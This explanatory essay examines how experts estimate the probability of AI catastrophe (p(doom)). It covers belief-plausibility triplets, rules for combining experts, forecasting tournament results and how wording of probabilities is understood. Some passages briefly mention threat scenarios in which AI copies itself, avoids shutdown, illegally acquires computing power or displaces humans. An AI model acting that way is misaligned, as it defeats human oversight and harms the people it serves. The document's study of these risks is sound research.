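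Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, has given the same probability range for different events. TechSpot quotes him giving a 10–20% chance that AI systems "will take over". 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports that he gave 10–20% as the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades, in an October 2026 interview with the *Guardian*. *In partial defence of p(doom)* credits Hinton with a figure above 50%. These figures could be consistent if his own reasoning implies the higher one and he lowers it to 10–20% to account for colleagues who are less worried.

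Hinton told CNN that people who estimate such probabilities are making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling". After Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that the figure was not based on science, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car if they heard it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

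The February 2026 survey used a more exact question. Before the Summit on Existential Security, its organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. These people mostly work on such risks because they already take them seriously, so their median is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

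The question specifies a date but combines two events, and it doesn't mention AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely and not necessarily bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans like today's no longer existed. A third expected most of the danger to come from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Two attendees with the same expectations could therefore have given very different answers.

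### Lohn's die

A precise question still leaves unclear how much the person answering knows. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting this separately from the probability. He argues that probability handles chance well but ignorance badly, and that ignorance dominates when people assess AI catastrophes.

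Lohn illustrates the idea with a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. How strongly should that person expect a star on the next roll? Lohn gives three answers:

- **Belief** is the strength of the evidence for a star. Only one side in six is known to have one, so belief is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides are known to be blank, so up to four could have stars, and plausibility is 4/6.
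- **Probability** is an estimate of how likely a star is. One of the three visible sides has a star, so if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, probability is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, measures ignorance. For someone who had seen all six sides, all three numbers would be equal.

For AI, Lohn suggests that experts state a triplet [C, N, I]. C is their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N their certainty that it won't, and I their ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To get a probability, Lohn leaves ignorance out and takes the share of the evidence that points towards catastrophe:

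p = C / (C + N)

This is why very different states of knowledge can produce the same P(doom). An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] knows everything there is to know and puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, since 0.25 / 1 = 0.25. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] knows almost nothing, but the little evidence available is three to one against catastrophe, so 0.001 / 0.004 is also 0.25. The plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

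Two people can also agree on the evidence for catastrophe and still give very different probabilities. Lohn shows that two groups with estimates of 0.1% and 25% could both have a belief of 0.0005 if their triplets were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. It is unclear whether the real groups thought this way, because nobody asked them. Lohn therefore wants policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

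### The Bayesian reply

In Bayesian statistics a probability is a degree of belief, and it already takes ignorance into account. A Bayesian looking at the die averages over everything the hidden sides might show, which gives the single number needed to make a decision. Suppose a ticket costs 30 cents and pays $1 if the die lands on a star. The ticket would be worth buying at the plausibility of 67% but not at the belief of 17%. With a probability of 33%, the Bayesian buys it, because it is worth 33 cents on average.

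The Cosmos Institute essay rejects this reply for AI catastrophe. It follows the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. The essay concedes that a person can always state a degree of belief, but argues that the number deserves trust only if feedback from the world can correct it. It notes that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline probability of the next pandemic. That is a fair description, but a government that spends a billion on pandemics and a million on asteroids has still made a judgment about relative danger, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

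The Bayesian can also object to Lohn's formula. Lohn remarks in a footnote that, from a Bayesian point of view, ignorance amounts to even odds. Splitting the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe still gives 25% for the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], but it gives 49.9% for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The formula also gives a strange result when an expert has no evidence against catastrophe. The triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] describes someone who is mostly ignorant, yet the formula converts it to 0.15 / 0.15, or 100%. So the claim that both of Lohn's experts mean 25% depends on a debatable rule for converting triplets into probabilities.

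The triplet does indicate how far new evidence could move the probability. A person who has seen the whole die and counted two stars will stay at 1/3. The person who has seen three sides will move to 1/2 if the next hidden side has a star and to 1/4 if it is blank. Both should pay the same for the ticket, but only the second should pay to see a hidden side. If the ticket costs 30 cents, that look is worth about 3 cents, because they can refuse the ticket if the side is blank.

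The effect is much larger for Lohn's second expert. If research turned a tenth of the whole triplet from ignorance into evidence for catastrophe, the formula's probability would rise from 25% to 97%. If the same amount became evidence against catastrophe, the probability would fall to 1%. Knowing how far the probability could move is more useful than the 25% to a government deciding whether to fund research before acting.

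A Bayesian can give the same information without a triplet, for example by saying "33%, but one more side would move me to 50% or 25%". This is arguably better because it specifies which evidence would matter. Lohn's questions have a practical advantage, because people who give a P(doom) seldom volunteer what would change it, and a policymaker can ask about evidence for and against without teaching anyone a new theory.

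### Combining experts who disagree

Belief and plausibility come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Its best-known problems arise when analysts combine several experts' judgments into one assessment.

Lohn's example has two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both are ignorant about the rest, neither has any evidence against catastrophe, and their combined belief rises to 32%, which is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8. If both are certain about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying the parts shows where they agree and where they clash:

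- agreement on catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- agreement on no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a belief and a plausibility of 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts largely read the same papers and study the same models. Logarithmic pooling, a third method that Lohn describes, probably suits them better. It resembles an average and gives about 17%. An analyst who starts with "15%" and "20%" can report anything from 3% to 32% as the combined belief, depending on what the experts meant and which rule applies.

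The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whom Lohn cites on paradoxical results, gave a counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and 1% sure of a brain tumour. Another is 99% sure of concussion and 1% sure of a tumour. Because the tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, Dempster's rule makes it certain, although both thought it very unlikely. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same result, so the doctors' overconfidence is partly to blame. If each doctor moved one percentage point from their preferred diagnosis to "don't know", the combined belief in a tumour would fall from 100% to 1.5%. The result therefore depends heavily on a tiny number that nobody can measure.

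Yager's rule avoids Zadeh's paradox, but its result can depend on the order in which the experts' opinions are combined. For example, two experts might be certain of catastrophe and a third certain that it won't happen. If an analyst combines the two who agree and then adds the third, the result is total ignorance. Starting with two who disagree and then adding the remaining expert gives certainty of catastrophe.

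Lohn concedes that these "strange and varied outcomes" are an important shortcoming, and that experts may be worse at judging belief and plausibility than probability, which they have practised more. The questions still seem worth asking, but analysts should be wary of merging the answers into one triplet and should probably show each expert's answers separately.

### How much a vague 50% tells a listener

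King thinks people should stop using P(doom) because two speakers can argue about their numbers without noticing that they have different events in mind. King would name the exact event to listeners who understand probability and use ordinary phrases such as "it's risky" with others. The slip from "the next decade" to "2030" supports this worry. A person who hears "I'm worried about AI" knows the statement is vague and may ask for details, but may not think to ask after hearing "over 10%" because it sounds complete.

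*In partial defence of p(doom)* agrees that the term has bad properties and isn't worth spreading, but argues that a person's answer quickly shows where they stand. An employee of an AI company who says "under 1%" probably disagrees with the author about the whole problem, while one who says "80%" disagrees only about what to do. In a debate on AI policy, the physicist Max Tegmark put his P(doom) above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball put his below 0.1%. Different dates or definitions are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and the audience learned a lot from it about why the two wanted different policies.

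Clara's answers ranged from 2% to 46%, which suggests that a listener who hears "10%" from one person and "25%" from another can't conclude that the second is more worried. But none of her answers was near 0.1%. Someone who says "50%" without explanation almost certainly regards AI catastrophe as a serious possibility, but the listener learns little else.

Harford asks whether the ritual exchange of these estimates is a good way to start serious conversations about AI. It can be, if the next question is "of what, and by when?" Answering that takes little effort. Hubinger's post gave an event and a date in twenty words. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) used two bracketed sentences to say that "x-risk" meant extinction caused by AI. Stating what the estimate is conditional on takes more thought, because the speaker has to decide what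 to assume governments and companies will do.

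## Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are reliable

A precisely worded forecast can still be unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with similar past cases, a theory from which the number is derived, or a good record of earlier forecasts, but that none of these works for AI extinction. They also think a government needs reasons it can defend in public before it imposes costly rules.

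### Past cases and theories

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers. The insurer has to decide which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For human extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

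More data would not necessarily help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal starts with a list of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose frequency falls very regularly as the death toll rises, and extends that trend to an attack that kills everyone. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists wipe out humanity within 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take the estimate very seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude in the number of deaths, and reaching extinction means extending it over seven more. If the trend bends down very slightly, the estimate falls by a factor of 1,000 or more.

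Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that forecasts can be useful even when no past case fits well. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, gives the war in Ukraine as an example. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% on February 11, two days after a news outlet announced that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on February 24.

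This example supports updating a numerical forecast as news comes in, but it is a single success chosen after the fact. Forecasters also had both a precedent and a direct warning, because Russia had seized Crimea eight years earlier and its troops were gathering at the border.

Forecasters can sometimes rely on theory when they lack past cases. No one has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. For AI, some researchers assume that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much less reliable than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control.

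Even for asteroids, as titotal points out, we can't use physics to estimate how likely people are to deflect one that is heading for Earth. Hickman accepts that asteroid estimates are steadier than AI estimates, but argues that a solid estimate of a tiny risk may be less useful to a government than a range of speculative arguments about a larger one. This argument makes sense for a government that has to divide its money between the two risks, but it assumes that the AI risk is larger, and the only evidence for that is the speculative arguments.

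### The persuasion tournament

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. The most thorough attempt to collect such judgments is probably the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The superforecasters had a record of accurate short-range forecasts, mostly about politics and economics.

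The tournament ran from June to October. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, joined teams, and argued with people from the other group. They could win prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so it used "reciprocal scoring" for questions that looked beyond 2030. Under this method, forecasters also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest.

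Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these median forecasts. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means that it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
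| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts also disagreed among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold difference.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The researchers suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because they had less reason to fear being proved wrong about distant events. Participants who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

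Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the less worried. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted others' forecasts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the equivalent fifth of experts, only five people, it was 0.24%. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Narayanan and Kapoor add that future participants could easily copy the published medians, so later tournaments could show more agreement without more knowledge.

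They also suspect that most of these estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasters mix with the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously. According to the tournament's main report, *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023), about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. This bias could help explain the experts' estimate of 3%, but it is a weaker objection to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

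Modesty can inflate an estimate too. titotal imagines a man called Ed who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because 1% would feel overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

Despite their different forecasts, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among threats to humanity.

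### Why the two sides stayed apart

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time for each disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the median concerned participant gave 25%, the two estimates that Lohn reconciled with triplets. By the end the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said the arguments they had heard were not what changed their minds.

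The initial gap doesn't show how much experts disagree in general, because the institute chose participants who disagreed. It is more informative that so much of the gap remained after the project. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Misunderstanding probably doesn't either, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

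The two groups even agreed about when powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a median 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

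Over a longer period, the groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. These outcomes are much broader than an existential catastrophe, so the sceptics hadn't adopted the concerned group's view. But anyone who saw only "0.1% against 25%" would wrongly conclude that the sceptics think AI is safe.

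Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to differences in general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

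Participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown without human help. Sceptics who distrusted theory said a real demonstration would move them, and the concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues expect the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points, or about 5%. Such a small effect is unsurprising because, as they point out, if a single short-term question could resolve the dispute, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

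### Who underestimated AI progress

Short-term questions can at least be checked. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with those answers. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

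| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone using these forecasts should prefer the superforecasters' turned out to be wrong on AI progress. They based it on earlier research which found that trained forecasters beat specialists.

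Over all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

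Should we now trust the experts' higher estimates of extinction? Multiplying the four ratios in the table makes the AI results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That would be right only if the results were independent, and they aren't, because the same improvements in language models led to all four. Still, the experts clearly had a better idea of how fast AI would improve.

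Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain only a small part of the disagreement about extinction, though. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The superforecasters might have given a higher figure if the question had said 2030 instead of 2070, but the institute didn't ask about that date.

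The institute also compared each person's short-term accuracy with their long-term forecasts and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were not reliably more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

Hickman expects that tracking who is repeatedly surprised by AI will show whose understanding to trust. This is reasonable for forecasts of AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts can help policymakers if the questions are clear. Their example of an unclear question comes from Metaculus, where users put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%, but the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. A good record on AI progress only shows that a forecaster can judge one of the steps that might lead to extinction.

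More evidence will come slowly, as the next large group of tournament questions won't have answers until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. Big Think reported that it would take 10 to 20 years even to begin to find out whether accurate short-term forecasters are also accurate over the long term. Before the tournament began, three of its designers, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit existential risk poorly because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

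In November 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys 339 experts roughly every month. Its frequent short-term questions should produce a record of accuracy on AI much faster than the tournament did. The institute's 2026 medians for the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 were 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. These are close to the range between the superforecasters' and the AI experts' medians in 2022. Estimates of the danger look much the same even though AI had advanced much faster than most people in the tournament expected. Different people gave the two sets of answers, so this doesn't show that any individual failed to update.

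### Checking a one-in-a-thousand forecast

Even a perfect record on 38 questions would be almost no evidence of how well someone estimates small risks. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of seeing no disasters would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The result is therefore consistent with the forecasts, but it would be even more likely if the true risks were much lower.

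| True chance of each disaster | Chance of seeing none in 1,000 cases | Chance of seeing none in 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 0.01% |

We would need to see about 3,000 cases without a disaster before we had good reason to think that a forecast of 0.1% was too high. To measure the true rate to within about half its value, we would need to see roughly 15 disasters, which at 0.1% means 15,000 cases. The cases also have to be independent and similar to the one we care about. A researcher could collect 3,000 answered questions about bankruptcies or house fires, but skill at forecasting those may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a brilliant election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year.

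They also make their own calculation about two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G knows it too but never reports a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they find that the Brier score would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably that F is better. The logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, would need about a hundred million. They conclude that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration.

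These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions, and one of them may get easier ones. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough with either score. About 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration is therefore detectable in principle, but the institute could score only 38 questions.

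Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens. They argue that an unsure forecaster should therefore lean towards the high end, which they call "exaggeration". The arithmetic is right, but that seems the wrong word for it. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by saying 0.505%. That is 50 times the lower figure, but if the forecaster is right to consider the two equally likely, it is also how often such events happen.

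### When the evidence fits both theories

The 2026 post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even a forecaster with unlimited computing power and perfect Bayesian reasoning would give a probability of AI catastrophe that depends on the theory they started with. The post calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same value for it on the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid impact is canonical because observations of orbits move everyone's estimates towards the same number.

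Suppose there are two theories about advanced AI. On the first, it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and on the second it has a 1% chance. Dan thinks the first theory is 80% likely to be true, so his overall estimate is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 40%. Eva thinks it is 5% likely, so her estimate is about 3.5%. If both theories predict everything seen so far equally well, that evidence will not bring their estimates closer together. Evidence that was 100 times as likely on the first theory as on the second would move Dan to about 50% and Eva to about 42%.

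The same news can also push people in opposite directions. The author's example is a new model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. Dan might see a dangerous ability, while Eva might see a way to fix the flaws before criminals find them. The gap between their estimates could then fluctuate instead of shrinking.

One objection is that an unprecedented event can still be predictable. If astronomers on a planet that had never been hit by anything saw an object the size of the Moon approaching, they could use physics to work out what would happen. The author accepts this but replies that those astronomers would agree on the physics, while people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanism. This seems to be the main difference between the two cases.

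A stronger objection is that the argument needs to show that the evidence fits the rival theories equally well, but only assumes it. People who argue about AI catastrophe appeal to facts about algorithms, economics and politics, and some of these can be checked. The argument includes the claim that a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the matter. But under a theory that gives powerful AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of a thousand safe years is about 0.004%. Only theories in which the danger starts later, for example once AI passes some level of ability, could remain plausible after such a record.

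The adversarial collaboration is a rough test of the assumption. At least half of the participants in each group could name a question whose answer they thought would be at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI causes a catastrophe. So the available evidence can separate the theories, but probably only a little by 2030.

The post also argues that no one can fully check whether a definition such as "the permanent loss of humanity's potential" has been met, since humanity might always recover later. This is a fair objection to vague questions, but it doesn't apply to the tournament's questions, which specified a population size and a date.

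One modest and useful proposal is for rival forecasters to agree before a test on what each result would mean. They might agree that any catastrophe would come after an AI system had illegally acquired $100 million worth of computing power on its own. Both sides would then count years without such an event as evidence.

### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument would matter even if the forecasts were somewhat better than they think. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that banned companies from publishing powerful models would have to justify the ban to everyone who stood to gain from those models. Citing an expert estimate of 3% would not justify the ban if the experts couldn't explain how they reached that number.

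They still want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. This is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no past cases, settled theory or track record behind it. Hickman asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, and which range of estimates the recommended policies suit. It also seems fair to ask that the policies work well if the risk is high.

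Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof and so have to defend their numbers first. This is a view about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and it gives no reason to think the risk is low. People who would be exposed to a dangerous technology without being asked could use the same principle against its developers, since reasonable people can also reject the belief that AI is safe.

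Marcus, who doesn't expect extinction soon, makes a similar point in *p(doom)*, written a year before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay: "Just because we can't estimate something well doesn't mean it can't kill us." Nobody can give a precise probability that synthetic biology will cause a catastrophe either, but Marcus thinks we should obviously take precautions against it.

The remaining disagreement is whether bad numbers are worse than none. Narayanan and Kapoor think experts turn vague fears into numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described a 15% chance of doom as optimistic. Hickman answers that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but with less precise words like "negligible".

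One of Hickman's examples supports this, though not in the way she intended. She imagines someone who gives AI extinction a one-in-a-million chance and a huge AI-assisted cyberattack a 1% chance. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction already gives one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. If the person had said only that extinction was "extremely unlikely" and would become "very unlikely" after an attack, nobody could have found the mistake.

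## How precision, wording and anchors change judgments

Hickman's example shows that numbers can expose a contradiction that words would hide, but not that people can judge risks as precisely as they can state them. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 12% chance may be unable to tell a 12% risk from a 15% one. Stating a judgment more precisely than the evidence or the judge's skill supports is usually called false precision. Researchers can measure it for events whose outcomes soon become known.

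### What rounding throws away

The largest test uses forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers competed in forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. An American intelligence research agency set the questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions and measured how much the Brier scores worsened. If the scores had stayed the same, the detail lost in rounding would have added nothing to the forecasts' accuracy.

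The researchers rounded forecasts by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into bands and moving each forecast to the middle of its band. The bands match the ways American intelligence analysts express uncertainty. With two bands, every forecast above 50% becomes 75%, which matches phrases like "we judge" that imply only that something is more likely than not. With three, the bands match low, moderate and high confidence. With seven, they match lists of terms that run from "remote" to "almost certain". One such list has equal bands, while the officially recommended one has uneven bands, with "even chance" covering only 45–55%.

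The table gives the median increase in the Brier score across questions, where a bigger increase means a bigger loss of accuracy.

| Forecasters | Two bands | Three bands | Seven equal bands | Seven official bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained people working in teams | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |
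| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most. The percentage increases in their error scores are so large partly because their original scores were close to zero. A 2% forecast for something that doesn't happen has an error score of 0.0004, and rounding the forecast to 25% raises that score to 0.0625.

Friedman and colleagues conclude that vague language wastes information, which is clearly true of "we judge" and "high confidence". But using the official list of seven terms made the typical score only about 1% worse, a difference few decision makers would notice. This figure understates the loss from using words, because it assumes that every reader knows each term's probability range and takes the midpoint.

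The ability to make fine distinctions seems learnable. Forecasters who had taken an hour of training, worked in a team or answered more questions could divide the probability scale into more bands before extra detail stopped helping, while education and skill with numbers made little difference. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide. This estimate is cautious, since a larger set of questions might reveal finer skill, but it gives little reason to think that even a superforecaster's 12% differs meaningfully from 15%.

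### When people have to give a number

Asking people for a word instead of a number can change their judgment, so it isn't the same as rounding their number afterwards. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with national security officials, most of them military officers, and with members of the public. Participants answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer either in percentages or by choosing from seven terms.

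Those who gave percentages were less accurate than those who used words, with Brier scores 14% worse among the officials and 11% worse among the public. This was mainly because they expressed more certainty. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for the officials who used words.

Some of this gap probably comes from the scoring. The list defined "remote" as anything from 0 to 14%, but many people use that word only for much smaller chances. Someone who thought an event had a 5% chance might have called it "very unlikely", which on this list meant at least 15%. When the researchers scored the answers using the meanings people usually give these terms, the gap shrank to 6% for the officials and 4% for the public.

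The weakest participants accounted for much of the rest. Among people who scored better than the median, those who used numbers did about as well as those who used words. This fits the rounding results, in which untrained people working alone lost almost no accuracy when their estimates were rounded to seven terms. Overconfidence is also fairly easy to reduce. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training reduced it significantly.

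The 2017 study found that percentages made participants more cautious than words did, contrary to the common worry that leaders will mistake a precise number for solid knowledge and act rashly. Participants read about a plan to rescue three hostages, with its chances described either in words or in percentages. In a group of 199 officials, average support for the raid was 5.33 on a seven-point scale with words and 4.52 with percentages. Support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. Members of the public were also more cautious when given percentages. In a separate group of 208 officials, who read three scenarios each, the drop in support was small enough to be due to chance.

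However, the participants who saw percentages may have been more cautious because they were given worse odds. The verbal version called it "unlikely" that the raid would hurt civilians, while the numerical version gave a 35% chance. People usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, according to the review of earlier research that the authors used to check their scoring. The chance of a successful rescue was 52% in the numerical version (0.65 × 0.8), but readers who gave "likely" and "very likely" their usual meanings of 69% and 85% would have put it at 59%. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that numbers make leaders reckless, but weaker evidence that numbers make them careful.

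### What readers hear in "likely"

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, America's military chiefs privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success. In their report, they told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report expected readers to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

Official definitions of such words do not help much. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from its reports to people in 24 countries and asked what probability each one conveyed. According to Fordham Now, a university news site, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. The European Union's food safety agency, EFSA, notes in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that readers'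 interpretations of the terms varied widely and overlapped, and that some readers put terms in the wrong order. It adds that letting readers consult the table of definitions helped only slightly.

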